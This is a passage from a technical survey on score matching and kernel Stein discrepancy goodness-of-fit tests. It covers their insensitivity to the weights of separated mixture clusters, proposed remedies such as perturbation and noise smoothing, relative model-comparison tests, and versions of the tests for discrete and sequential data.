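*Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Key and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Fisher divergence between two mixtures that differ only in their weights can be exactly zero, not just very small. This happens when the clusters occupy separate regions with zero probability in between, because the two mixtures then have the same score wherever they have any probability. The earlier argument that equal scores imply equal distributions holds only on a connected region.

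How much this matters depends on how the model is used. Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that a model with the wrong weights may still be good enough for removing noise from images, because that task needs only local slopes.

### The KSD has the same weakness

KSD² is the average of δ(x)·δ(y)k(x, y) over pairs of data points, where δ is the score error. If the kernel never exceeds 1, KSD² can't exceed the square of the average length of δ. For data from one cluster and a model that divides its probability equally between two clusters of unit variance at a distance Δ, this gives

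KSD² ≤ (π/2)·exp(−Δ²/4)

At Δ = 12 the bound is about 4 × 10^−16. In the earlier example with a Gaussian kernel, the estimate's standard deviation under a correct model was 1.49/n, so it would take about 4 × 10^15 data points to make it as small as the bound.

Changing the kernel doesn't help. Wenliang and Kanagawa computed the optimal critics for Gaussian and inverse multiquadric kernels with widths from 0.5 to 10, and all of them were almost zero. A neural critic has the same limitation, since the optimal one is proportional to the score error.

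Here the KSD is positive but far too small to measure, which is consistent with the theorem that it is zero only for equal distributions. The convergence guarantee for the inverse multiquadric kernel also covers these mixtures. However, Wenliang and Kanagawa note that the constants used to bound the distance between distributions by the Stein discrepancy can be very large, because they depend on a rate with a factor exponential in the distance between clusters.

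This weakness is a particular problem when judging samplers, because a chain that never leaves one cluster can have a very low KSD. It also affects Stein variational gradient descent, a sampler that moves a set of points using the target's score and a kernel. Wenliang and Kanagawa found that the points can stop moving when they have missed a cluster or are divided between clusters in the wrong proportions, and that where they end up depends heavily on where they started.

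### What happens to a test's power

Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, consider data from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and a model that adds a second cluster of the same shape, displaced by a vector Δ. They prove that if the sample size n grows more slowly than exp(‖Δ‖²/64) as the clusters move apart, the power of the KSD goodness-of-fit test falls to its significance level, so the test rejects the wrong model no more often than it would reject a correct one.

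The proof compares the test statistic with the one computed using the data's own score, which behaves exactly as it would under a correct model. When the Fisher divergence F is small, n times the difference between the two statistics is at most of order n√F. Since F shrinks faster than exp(−‖Δ‖²/32), n√F goes to zero whenever n grows more slowly than exp(‖Δ‖²/64).

The test loses power at much smaller separations than the theorem suggests. At a separation of 6, exp(36/64) is only 1.8, but in Liu and colleagues' one-dimensional simulation with 1,000 data points, the power was close to the level of 0.05 from that separation onwards. This is because the bound in the previous subsection limits KSD² to 0.0002 at Δ = 6, while the estimate's standard deviation with 1,000 points is about 0.0015.

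KSDAgg, which combines many kernels, and the finite-set test with optimised locations did equally badly. In a second simulation, the researchers kept the clusters at a separation of 6 and varied the proportion of data in each, from all in one cluster to all in the other. The power of all three tests stayed close to 0.05 throughout.

### Flattening the model

Wenliang and Kanagawa suggest adding noise to the data so that the clusters spread into the gap, and flattening the model to match by raising its density q to a power β between 0 and 1. Flattening is easy because the score of q^β is β times the score of q. For each noise level, they choose the β that gives the smallest KSD. This β has a simple formula because KSD² is quadratic in β. They then report the largest of these minimum KSDs across all noise levels. They call this the temperature-matched KSD, because physicists describe this flattening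 as raising the temperature.

In their experiments, this quantity was more sensitive to the weights than the ordinary KSD and had smaller estimation errors, but it still couldn't reliably identify the correct weight of 0.5.

It isn't a valid discrepancy either. For data from N(0, 1), the earlier model C, N(0, 1/4), gets a value of zero because flattening it can reproduce the noisy data perfectly. For other distributions, a correct model can get a positive value. Wenliang and Kanagawa therefore recommend the method only for finding isolated clusters after an ordinary KSD test.

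Flattening also changes the clusters' weights. If two clusters of the same shape hold 90% and 10% of the probability, flattening with β = ½ changes these weights to 75% and 25%, whereas adding noise leaves them unchanged.

### Moving the data between clusters

Liu and colleagues keep the model fixed and move each data point with MCMC steps that leave the model's distribution unchanged. They then run the KSD test on the moved points. If the data came from the model, the moved points follow it too, so the usual bootstrap still gives the correct level for large samples. If the model is wrong, the moves can turn an error that the KSD misses into one it detects.

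The procedure has four steps:

1. Run an optimiser from many starting points to find the model's modes, which are the local minima of its energy, and the curvature at each one.
2. For each data point, pick two modes at random and propose a jump by the displacement between them, adjusted for differences in cluster shape and multiplied by a factor θ.
3. Accept or reject the jump with a Metropolis–Hastings rule, which needs only energy differences, and repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
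4. Compute the KSD of the moved points.

The factor θ has to differ slightly from 1. At θ = 1, a point that jumps between two clusters of the same shape lands in the corresponding place in the other cluster, so the jumps change the clusters' proportions but not their shapes, and the KSD stays near zero. With a slightly different θ, arriving points land off centre. Arrivals and departures still balance everywhere if the model is correct, but if the proportions are wrong, the imbalance distorts the clusters' shapes, which the KSD can detect.

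The moves must not be able to explore the whole space, because a chain that could do so would eventually turn any starting data into samples from the model, erasing the evidence against the model.

Liu and colleagues tried two versions. The first sums the KSDs for the unmoved data and for 51 values of θ between 0.5 and 1.5. Including the unmoved data ensures that the total is zero only if the distributions are equal. The second selects one θ on held-out data and adds its KSD to that of the unmoved data. In the two-cluster simulations, both had almost perfect power. In a 50-dimensional example with 20 clusters, both gained power as the error in the proportions grew, while the unperturbed tests did poorly throughout.

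They also tested samples for a Bayesian problem of locating sensors, using ten runs of an MCMC method at each of three step sizes. With the smallest step size, the samples clearly missed some clusters. The version with one selected θ rejected eight of the ten samples, while the version that sums over θ and all the unperturbed tests rejected none. With the largest step size, the samples also missed clusters, but the ordinary KSD test rejected all ten, so the KSD can sometimes detect a missing cluster.

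The method depends on step 1, finding the modes and their curvatures, which Liu and colleagues warn can be extremely hard and slow in high dimensions. They also caution that the jumps suit clusters shaped roughly like ellipsoids. An extra cluster in the model is particularly easy to miss because there are no data nearby from which to start the optimiser.

### Mixing in a known distribution

Zhang and colleagues connect the clusters by mixing the same broad density m into both the data and the model:

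p̃ = βp + (1 − β)m and q̃ = βq + (1 − β)m

The new divergence is the Fisher divergence between p̃ and q̃. The example with unit-variance clusters at −5 and +5 uses β = 0.5 and m = N(0, 9). Near the left cluster, the mixed model is approximately βw·g₁ + (1 − β)m, so changing w now changes the balance between g₁ and m, and therefore the score. The new divergence is zero only when p = q, even if the clusters occupy completely separate regions.

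An evaluator must add the known density m to the *normalised* model, exp(−E)/Z, so computing the score of q̃ requires Z, the constant that score-based methods were meant to avoid.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in training by fitting a new energy-based model to data mixed with draws from m. They then estimate the model's normalising constant, Z, once and subtract m. On a mixture of four Gaussians in two dimensions, this reduced the KL divergence from 3.52 nats with ordinary score matching to 0.17. On three concentric rings, it fell from 0.22 to 0.01. In both cases they computed Z by numerical integration, which is possible only in very low dimensions.

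### Adding noise to both distributions

Adding Gaussian noise to both the data and the model also connects the clusters without changing their weights. As the noise increases, the clusters overlap and their weights begin to affect the score where there are data.

The total effect over all noise levels is exactly the KL divergence. Let pₜ and qₜ be the two densities after adding noise of variance t. Noise spreads probability in the same way that heat spreads, so

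∂pₜ/∂t = ½Δpₜ and ∂qₜ/∂t = ½Δqₜ

where Δ is again the Laplacian. Differentiating the KL divergence, ∫ pₜ log(pₜ/qₜ) dx, and dropping the change in pₜ's total probability, which is zero, gives

d/dt KL(pₜ‖qₜ) = ½ ∫ Δpₜ · log(pₜ/qₜ) dx − ½ ∫ (pₜ/qₜ) · Δqₜ dx

Integrating each term by parts, and writing s_p and s_q for the scores of pₜ and qₜ, turns this into

−½ ∫ pₜ s_p·(s_p − s_q) dx + ½ ∫ pₜ s_q·(s_p − s_q) dx = −½ F(pₜ‖qₜ)

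This is the relation by Lyu quoted earlier. Adding up the changes from no noise to noise of variance T gives

KL(p‖q) = ½ ∫₀ᵀ F(pₜ‖qₜ) dt + KL(p_T‖q_T)

The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, because enough noise makes the two distributions nearly identical.

The next table applies this to the first row of the previous table, where the data come from the left cluster and the model gives the clusters equal weight. The KL divergence falls at a rate equal to half the Fisher divergence.

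| Noise variance | Standard deviation of each noisy cluster | Halved Fisher divergence | KL divergence still remaining (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000000055 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0047 | 0.689 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.0152 | 0.633 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.0139 | 0.527 |
| 35 | 6 | 0.0062 | 0.337 |
| 143 | 12 | 0.0007 | 0.111 |

At a noise variance of 8, the Fisher divergence is about 280,000 times its value without noise. An evaluator who stopped at a variance of 3 would find only 0.004 of the 0.693 nats.

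*Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) proves a statistical counterpart of this result. In its model, each response follows one of two regression equations with opposite coefficients, and the data do not show which one. The paper shows that fitting the scores over the whole range of noise levels estimates the coefficients and the mixing proportions as precisely as maximum likelihood in large samples, provided that the signal left at the highest noise level goes to zero as the sample grows. At any single noise level, however, the gradient that should correct the proportions still vanishes as the components move apart.

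### A sensitivity index for diffusion models

Diffusion models learn scores at many noise levels. In July 2026 Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, proposed a measure of how much those scores reveal about the weights. Let D(w, w*) be the squared difference between the scores of mixtures with weights w and w*, averaged over the noisy data and a weighted range of noise levels. The diffusion score sensitivity index is

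L(w*) = the smallest value of D(w, w*)/(w − w*)² over all w

It follows that the squared error in the weight is at most D/L. When L is large, a small score error guarantees accurate weights.

For two Gaussian clusters at a distance of 9, the text gives a minimum L of 0.37 over all true weights, while a figure caption gives 0.27. With an average score error of 0.001, the weight could be off by at most 0.05 using the first value, or 0.06 using the second. L also rises with the distance between the clusters, while the Fisher divergence without noise falls sharply.

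Dennehy and colleagues prove a positive lower bound on L for two Gaussians of the same spherical shape, in any number of dimensions. The bound becomes very weak when the weights are uneven. For example, one factor in its formula is about 0.003 when the true weight is 0.1 and the candidate weights lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

Dennehy and colleagues also prove a minimax result for more general pairs of clusters, about estimating the weight from a score function observed with random error. The bounds involve A, which measures how large a change in weight can accompany a given change in the score, and ε, which depends on the size of the random error. With the score at a noise level where the clusters overlap, the best estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at most 2A²ε². With only the score of the original distribution, the best estimator's worst-case error is at least 4A²ε². The proven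 gap is a factor of two, under conditions that they say nobody can check computationally.

Adding noise makes the score function reveal more about the weights, which doesn't break the rule that noise can't create information. The rule concerns the data points themselves, and anyone with clean data can already estimate the weights by counting the points in each cluster.

An experiment with handwritten digits, 40% ones and 60% eights, shows why the choice of noise levels matters. With a standard schedule of noise levels, a diffusion model reproduced the proportion of ones with a relative error of 1%. When Dennehy and colleagues changed the schedule to make the index ten times smaller, the error rose to 31%, although the individual digits looked about as good. Computing the index requires the true weight and the true scores, so for real data they had to substitute a trained model for the true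 distribution.

### When intermediate noise doesn't help

OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (January 2026). They study models that have a separate energy function for each noise level. At the highest noise levels the clusters have merged, so training can find the right proportions. At lower levels the clusters are still separate, and training can get the proportions wrong while barely increasing the loss. Because the training objective averages over all levels, they conclude that it may remain insensitive to the proportions overall.

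The two results are compatible because the KL formula requires qₜ to be the original model plus noise, and a network that returns an energy for each noise level doesn't have to satisfy this. Its energy at zero noise can give the clusters the wrong weights even if its energies at high noise are correct. A diffusion sampler starts from high noise, and its samples largely settle into clusters while the scores still depend on the weights. The samples can therefore have the right proportions even when exp(−E) at zero noise has the wrong ones.

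OuYang and colleagues show that matching the derivative of log-density with respect to the noise level can fail in the same way. If two clusters stay separate over a range of noise levels, the model can have the wrong relative constant between them throughout that range. This matters for Guth and colleagues' dual score matching, which uses that derivative to normalise image densities.

Their method also trains the energies to classify which noise level a point came from. This objective uses the values of the log-densities and not just their slopes, so it depends on the weights. On a 40-cluster mixture in 128 dimensions, adding it reduced the classification loss from 384 to 4.4, with nearly the same Fisher divergence (6.9 against 6.8). This comparison favours the method, which is trained to minimise the classification loss. The high loss without the added objective also doesn't prove that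 the cluster weights were wrong, because ordinary score training leaves the constant at each noise level undetermined, which can also raise the loss. Experiments that combine the densities of two models provide better evidence, because the added objective preserved the proportions of separate regions much better in them.

### What this means for a plain energy-based model

An evaluator who has a single energy E and no versions of it at other noise levels needs the score of the smoothed model to use the KL formula. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both note that this score is generally intractable. It can be written as

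∇ log qₜ(y) = (x̄ − y)/t

where x̄ is the average of x under a density proportional to exp(−E(x) − ‖x − y‖²/(2t)). Z cancels, but estimating x̄ requires MCMC for every noisy data point y.

With little noise, the added term keeps x close to y, which makes sampling easy, but the clusters don't overlap and the score doesn't reveal their weights. With enough noise to reveal the weights, the sampler has to move between clusters. For example, if the model has w = 0.001, the noise variance is 8 and a noisy data point is at y = −6, about a quarter of the probability that determines x̄ belongs to the cluster at +6. A chain that starts at the data point won't reach that cluster, so the estimated score will be that of the left cluster alone. This is also the data's score, so the model will again appear perfect.

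Noise smoothing is therefore practical in only a few cases. Gaussian mixtures remain Gaussian mixtures after smoothing, so their smoothed scores have a formula. Restricted Boltzmann machines with continuous visible units are Gaussian mixtures too, and the formula is usable if they have few enough hidden units to sum over all the hidden states. In two or three dimensions, numerical integration works, though it also gives Z. If a sampler can move freely between clusters, the evaluator can instead count the model samples in each cluster and compare the proportions with those in the data.

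For other energy-based models, comparing energies between clusters is a rougher check. If two clusters have the same shape, the difference between their minimum energies equals the log of the ratio of their weights. For example, if a model gives two such clusters weights of 0.1 and 0.9, their minimum energies differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, but they should be equal if the data are split evenly. For clusters of different shapes, the curvature at each minimum gives an approximate correction. This check can reveal wrong proportions between known clusters, but detecting an extra cluster still requires searching for low-energy regions far from the data.

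## Choosing between models that are all imperfect

A goodness-of-fit test rejects any slightly wrong model once there is enough data. Suppose the model is N(0, 1) and the data come from N(0.01, 1). With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, KSD² is 0.000058. With a million data points, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.0000015 if the model were correct, so the estimate averages 39 standard deviations above zero and the test will almost certainly reject the model. *Informative Features for Model Comparison* (Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison of GANs by Yamada and colleagues in which an MMD test rejected every one.

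Comparing p-values doesn't help, because a p-value depends on how noisy the test is for that model as well as on the size of the misfit. For data from N(0, 1) and the same kernel, the model N(0.5, 1) has a KSD² of 0.144 and N(0, 4) has 0.108, so N(0, 4) is closer. But the bootstrap values for N(0.5, 1) are about twice as spread out. With 40 data points, the KSD² estimate averages 3.3 bootstrap standard deviations above zero for N(0.5, 1) and 5.2 for N(0, 4), so the closer model tends to get the smaller p-value. With much more data, both p-values reach the smallest value the bootstrap can give.

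### Testing which model is closer

A relative test compares the two misfits directly. The null hypothesis is that model A fits no worse than model B:

KSD²(A) ≤ KSD²(B)

Rejecting it is evidence that B is closer to the data, even if both models are wrong. Bounliphone and colleagues built such a test for the MMD, and Lim, Yamada and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Stein Tests for Multiple Model Comparison*, extended it to the KSD. The analyst computes the unbiased estimates U_A and U_B from the same n data points and rejects the null at the 0.05 level if

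√n · (U_A − U_B)/σ > 1.645

To find σ, let g_A(x) be the average of the Stein kernel h_A(x, y) over data points y, and define g_B in the same way. For large n, the difference U_A − U_B is approximately normal around its true value, with variance σ²/n, where

σ² = 4 · Var[g_A(x) − g_B(x)]

The analyst can estimate the variance over data points x from the row averages of the two n by n tables, without a bootstrap. Using the same data for both models helps because noise that affects both estimates equally cancels.

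The theorem in Lim and colleagues' paper omits the factor of 4, although the proof includes it. An analyst who left it out would halve the standard error, and the test would then reject the null for about 21% of datasets when the two models were equally good.

The normal limit fails when σ is zero. This happens if both models are exact, because g is then zero everywhere by Stein's identity. The limit can also fail for two nearly exact models if they differ from the data only in ripples too fine for the KSD to detect. Both g functions are then almost zero, leaving noise of order 1/n that isn't normally distributed. Kanagawa, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Stein Test for Comparing Latent Variable Models*, warn that the normal approximation can then understate the noise and produce false rejections. They advise first checking that the two models differ, for example with a two-sample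 test.

### Where one model beats another

The relative test takes time proportional to n². Jitkrittum and colleagues made a linear-time version from the finite-set Stein discrepancy. They again use a separate part of the data to choose the test locations, but now pick those where B's advantage is largest relative to the noise. If the test rejects, the locations show where B fits better.

"Better" here refers to the shape of the density. In one example, the data come equally from two bell-shaped clusters, and each model contains only one of them. The Stein version of the test favours each model at its own cluster because the slope of the log-density is right there, even though the model puts twice as much probability in that cluster as it should. A companion test that uses samples from the models compares amounts of probability instead. It finds no difference, because at each cluster one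 model's excess equals the other's shortfall.

The Stein test can detect very small differences in shape. In one experiment, the data came from a restricted Boltzmann machine, and the two models were copies of it with one weight changed, by 0.3 in one copy and 0.35 in the other. With 2,000 points, the Stein test had high power to identify the closer copy, while the sample-based tests had low power.

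The companion test is the only option for GANs, because they have no density. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained one GAN on smiling faces and another on non-smiling faces, then compared both with 2,000 real non-smiling faces. At a significance level of 0.01, the test correctly identified the non-smiling GAN as the better model in 57% of 100 trials with ten locations, 97% with twenty and all of them with forty. They also compared two stages in the training of a GAN on handwritten digits, and found that two more passes through the training data had improved its sixes but made its threes and nines worse.

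### More than two candidates

One way to compare several models is to take the one with the lowest estimated KSD as a reference and test each of the others against it. Using the same data for both steps biases the tests in favour of the reference, because its estimate may be the lowest only by chance.

Lim and colleagues offer two solutions, RelMulti and RelPSI. RelMulti chooses the reference on one part of the data, runs the tests on the rest, and adjusts for the number of tests. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the models it declares worse than the best. RelPSI uses all the data for both steps and raises the threshold to account for the selection. It controls the false positive rate, which is the expected share of the models tied for best that it wrongly declares worse.

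When RelPSI compares two models, the reference has the lower estimate by construction, so the standardised difference is always positive. If the models are equally good, this difference follows the positive half of a normal curve, which raises the 95% threshold from 1.645 to 1.96. Splitting the data in half, as RelMulti does, reduces power more, because a threshold of 1.645 on half the data is equivalent to 2.33 on all of it. Lim and colleagues prove that with enough data RelPSI detects at least as many of the worse models as RelMulti.

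They tried both methods on the locations of crimes in Chicago, with 2,000 points per trial and 100 trials. The candidate models were mixtures of one, two and five Gaussians, an autoregressive network (MADE) and a normalising flow (MAF). The table shows the results for RelPSI.

| Model | Had the lowest KSD | Declared worse than the best | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gaussian | 0% | 42% | 2.64 |
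| 2 Gaussians | 1% | 28% | 2.55 |
| 5 Gaussians | 62% | 2% | 2.38 |
| MADE | 1% | 26% | 2.53 |
| MAF | 36% | 0% | 2.25 |

All five models have exact likelihoods, so the KSD can be checked against them. Selecting by likelihood gave MAF in every trial, while selecting by KSD gave the five-Gaussian mixture more often. Lim and colleagues suggest that the likelihood favours MAF because it doesn't penalise complexity. This is unconvincing if the likelihood was measured on held-out data, where overfitting lowers it. A simpler explanation is that the two measures weight errors differently. The KSD test was also weak here, since the single Gaussian came out worse in fewer than half the trials, even though it trails MAF by 0.39 nats per point. When the likelihood is available, it is the better way to choose between models like these.

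### Models with hidden variables

Many models with a hidden variable z have no formula for the score that a KSD needs. Kanagawa and colleagues use the identity

∇ log q(x) = average of ∇ₓ log q(x|z) over z drawn from q(z|x)

Differentiating q(x) = ∫ q(x|z)q(z) dz under the integral sign and dividing by q(x) shows that the score of q(x) is the average of the score of q(x|z) over the posterior q(z|x). The score of q(x|z) is usually easy to compute. For each data point x, the analyst therefore samples z from the posterior with MCMC, averages the scores of q(x|z), and puts the result in the KSD formula.

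Noise in the averages does little harm because the unbiased KSD estimate multiplies only the scores of different data points, whose chains are independent. The noise averages out even with one draw of z per point, though more draws make the estimate steadier. Chains that haven't converged are a bigger problem because they bias the score, and the test counts the sampler's error as the model's. This bias must shrink faster than 1/√n for the normal limit to hold.

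Kanagawa and colleagues first used a model whose exact score is known, with 50 observed and 10 hidden dimensions. The test had practically the same power with MCMC scores as with exact ones. They then compared topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of topics, using a version of the KSD for discrete data (described in the next section). Each document had 50 words from a vocabulary of 100. The sparsity parameter, which controls how far a document concentrates on one topic, was 0.1 for the data, 0.9 for the better model and 1.1 for the worse one. The table shows how often each test preferred the better model at the 0.05 level.

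| Documents | Relative MMD test | Relative KSD test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7% | 16.3% |
| 200 | 16.0% | 54.0% |
| 300 | 31.0% | 69.0% |

In principle, the identity also applies to variational autoencoders, which have no score formula either. But the evaluator would have to run a Markov chain over the hidden variables for every test image, and those chains may converge slowly.

### Tolerating a stated amount of misfit

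A relative test doesn't show whether the better model is any good, so another approach is to test a single model but allow it some error. Liu and Briol (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, replace the hypothesis that the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) is zero with the hypothesis that it is at most θ. Their test subtracts θ from the estimated KSD (unsquared, and computed with each point also paired with itself) and rejects the model if the remainder exceeds the square root of the usual bootstrap threshold. This works because the KSD is the length of an average vector. By the triangle inequality, the estimate can exceed the true KSD by at most the length of the sampling error, which the bootstrap estimates.

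To choose θ, the analyst can state what share of the data may be corrupted. Suppose a share ε comes from an arbitrary distribution r and the rest from the model. The critics average zero under the model, so the KSD is exactly ε times the KSD of r. The squared KSD of r can't exceed τ, the largest value of h_q(x, x), so setting

θ = ε√τ

covers every possible r. For an ordinary kernel and the model N(0, 1), τ is infinite, because h_q(x, x) grows like x². Liu and Briol therefore multiply the kernel by w(x)w(y), where w(x) = (1 + ‖x‖²)^(−1/2), which limits the influence of distant points. This "tilting" isn't enough by itself. With θ = 0, a tilted test tolerates a share of corrupted data that shrinks faster than 1/√n, but eventually rejects if the share is fixed.

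The experiment used 500 samples from a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 visible and 10 hidden units, with some samples replaced by outliers. With θ set for 10% contamination, the robust test rejected at most 5% of the time when outliers made up 10% or less of the data, and its rejection rate approached 100% above that level. The ordinary and tilted tests rejected too often. The robust test took 0.84 seconds, while generating the samples by MCMC took 58 seconds, so two-sample tests, which need samples from the model, would have been far slower.

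The tolerance also covers errors that the analyst didn't intend to allow. For the model N(0, 1) and a tilted inverse multiquadric kernel of width 1, τ is about 1.63, so tolerating 5% contamination means setting θ = 0.064. Data from N(0.09, 1) have a KSD below θ, so the test will accept a shift of 0.09 in the mean at any sample size. In another experiment, Liu and Briol set θ to allow tails as heavy as those of a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and the test lost all its power.

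Any goodness-of-fit test can pass a poor model if data are scarce. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* instead takes as its null hypothesis that the misfit is at least a chosen margin, so rejection is evidence that the model is close enough. However, it still measures misfit with a KSD or an MMD. A test using the KSD could certify the earlier two-cluster model, which puts 99.9% of its probability where there are no data, because that model's KSD is almost zero.

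### The winner can depend on the kernel

Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that their test can favour one model at one set of locations and the other model at another set, and that the relative MMD test depends on its kernel in the same way. The KSD does too, as a simple example shows. Let the data come from N(0, 1), and compare the models N(0.3, 1) and N(0, 4) using a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ. Averaging the products of score errors gives

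KSD² of N(0.3, 1) = 0.09 · c

KSD² of N(0, 4) = 0.5625 · c/(ℓ² + 2)

where c = ℓ/√(ℓ² + 2) is the average of the kernel over pairs of data points. The two are equal when ℓ² + 2 = 6.25, or ℓ ≈ 2.06. The last column of the table gives the average standardised difference in the relative test with 1,000 data points.

| Kernel width | KSD² of N(0.3, 1) | KSD² of N(0, 4) | Closer model | Standardised difference |
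|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.108 | N(0.3, 1) | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.020 | N(0, 4) | 3.6 |

An analyst could therefore report a highly significant result in favour of either model. Both reports would be correct, because each kernel defines a different null hypothesis. A very wide kernel gives all pairs nearly equal weight, so the cancellation described earlier for N(0, 4) becomes almost complete and hides the model's doubled standard deviation. The KL divergence (0.045 against 0.318) and the Fisher divergence (0.09 against 0.5625) both favour N(0.3, 1).

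Using the median distance between data points as the default width doesn't avoid the problem. That distance is 0.95 here, which favours N(0.3, 1). If the data have additional independent standard normal coordinates that both models describe perfectly, the crossover stays at 2.06, but the median distance rises to 1.67 in two dimensions and 2.18 in three. From three dimensions onwards, this default favours N(0, 4), although neither model's error has changed. In ten dimensions, the KSD² of the shifted model is 3.3 times that of the broad one.

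Changing the Stein operator, which Xu showed can affect a test's power, could also change the ranking.

A KSD ranking therefore compares score errors after a particular kernel has smoothed them. To make the ranking more informative, an analyst can choose the kernel width before seeing the results, based on which errors matter in the application, and also report the ranking at several other widths. Even a ranking that holds at every width can disagree with the likelihood. For the earlier models A, N(0.78, 1), and B, N(0, 4), A's KSD² is more than twice B's at every Gaussian kernel width, but A's KL divergence is slightly lower.

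## Discrete data, sequences and models that offer only samples

Text, graphs and black-and-white images have no score, because a word, a link or an on-off pixel can't change by a tiny amount. The usual replacement compares a data point x with a neighbour x′, such as the same image with one pixel flipped:

q(x′)/q(x) = exp(E(x) − E(x′))

Z cancels in the ratio of two states' probabilities, as it does in the MCMC acceptance rule. These ratios also determine the whole distribution. With three states, if B is 0.6 times as probable as A and C is two thirds as probable as B, the probabilities are in the proportions 5 : 3 : 2, so they must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions via Stein Discrepancy* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the ratios determine the distribution for any number of variables, provided that every state has positive probability.

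### A Stein identity made of ratios

Arrange the states in a cycle, A → B → C → A, and write x⁺ for the state after x and x⁻ for the one before. For a critic f, define

(T_q f)(x) = f(x⁻) − [q(x⁺)/q(x)] · f(x)

Its average over the model is

Σ q(x) f(x⁻) − Σ q(x⁺) f(x) = 0

because both sums contain the same terms in a different order. For instance, f(A) is multiplied by q(B) in each. The table uses the critic that is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere.

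| State | Model q | Data p | q(x⁺)/q(x) | (T_q f)(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 1 = 0 under the model. Under the data it averages 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.16, because B is more common relative to A in the data than under the model. The critics that are 1 only at B or only at C give data averages of −0.067 and −0.1. With a kernel that is 1 for identical states and 0 otherwise, KSD² is the sum of the squares of these three data averages, 0.040.

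With several variables, the operator has one such term for each variable i, which changes that variable and leaves the others alone. Writing rᵢ(x) for the ratio q(xⁱ⁺)/q(x), the Stein kernel is

h_q(x, y) = Σᵢ [k(xⁱ⁻, yⁱ⁻) − rᵢ(x) k(x, yⁱ⁻) − rᵢ(y) k(xⁱ⁻, y) + rᵢ(x) rᵢ(y) k(x, y)]

The rest of the test, including the bootstrap, is the same as for continuous data. A kernel that depends only on whether x and y are identical is useless for large images, because two of them almost never match. Yang and colleagues instead use exp(−H), where H is the share of positions at which x and y differ.

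*Stein Variational Inference for Discrete Distributions* (2020) instead converts the discrete data and model into continuous ones, then applies a KSD that uses the score of a smooth substitute density.

### Results on spins, pixels and networks

Yang and colleagues tried their test on three models with intractable constants:

- an Ising model, which is a 10 by 10 grid of spins that tend to agree with their neighbours, with the wrong temperature
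- a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 visible and 25 hidden on-off units, with noise added to its weights
- a model of networks with 20 nodes, whose energy depends on the numbers of links, of pairs of links that share a node, and of triangles

Each setting had 500 trials, and in each trial the data were equally likely to come from the model or from an altered version. The Stein test was compared with an MMD test that used as many model samples as data points, with each sample taken from the end of a separate 100,000-step chain. Both tests rejected correct models about 5% of the time or less, and the Stein test missed fewer wrong models in most settings. The chains were so long that bad samples probably don't explain the Stein test's advantage, although the MMD test might have done better with more samples.

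The MMD test had higher power in one case, when the data came from a network model with a slightly positive parameter for pairs of links that share a node (between 0 and roughly 0.05, against 0 in the tested model). Yang and colleagues suspect that such a change subtly alters the shape of the whole network, whereas their ratios compare networks that differ by a single link. They suggest building operators from larger changes.

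### A discrete Fisher divergence

Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood*, avoid the choice of kernel by averaging squared errors in the ratios:

average over p of Σᵢ [q(xⁱ⁻)/q(x) − p(xⁱ⁻)/p(x)]²

Multiplying out the square and reordering the sum removes the unknown ratios of the data, much as integration by parts does for the Fisher divergence. What remains is

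average over p of Σᵢ [(q(xⁱ⁻)/q(x))² − 2q(x)/q(xⁱ⁺)] + a constant that is the same for all models

In the three-state example the divergence is 0.232. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of data points, and the method also works for counts with no upper limit. Matsubara and colleagues use the divergence to fit parameters, but because it is a proper scoring rule, an evaluator can also rank models by its average on held-out data. Like the continuous version, it barely changes when a model gives the wrong proportions to clusters separated by very improbable states, because changing a cluster's total probability leaves the ratios between probabilities within the cluster unchanged.

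### Sequences of different lengths

Sentences and proteins vary in length, so a fixed list of variables doesn't describe them. Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2022), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, use an operator that works with any set of neighbours:

(T_q f)(x) = Σ over neighbours y of x: [q(y)/(q(x) + q(y))] · (f(y) − f(x))

In the average over the model, each pair of neighbours x and y appears twice, once in each direction. Both terms have the weight q(x)q(y)/(q(x) + q(y)), but f(y) − f(x) changes sign, so they cancel. The cancellation requires x to be a neighbour of y whenever y is a neighbour of x. The factor in square brackets is always less than 1, whereas a plain ratio can be very large at a data point to which the model assigns low probability.

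Here, a sequence's neighbours are the sequences that differ from it by one insertion, deletion or replacement, either near the end or anywhere. The comparison of the versions used 12 pairs of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on the last one or two. The table shows rejection rates for six of these pairs, using a kernel that counts the short runs of symbols two sequences share.

| Difference between model and data | Stein, edits to the last symbol | Stein, edits anywhere | MMD |
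|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk that sometimes stands still, 30 short sequences | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Unrelated second-order chains, 8 short sequences | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated second-order chains, 8 long sequences | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
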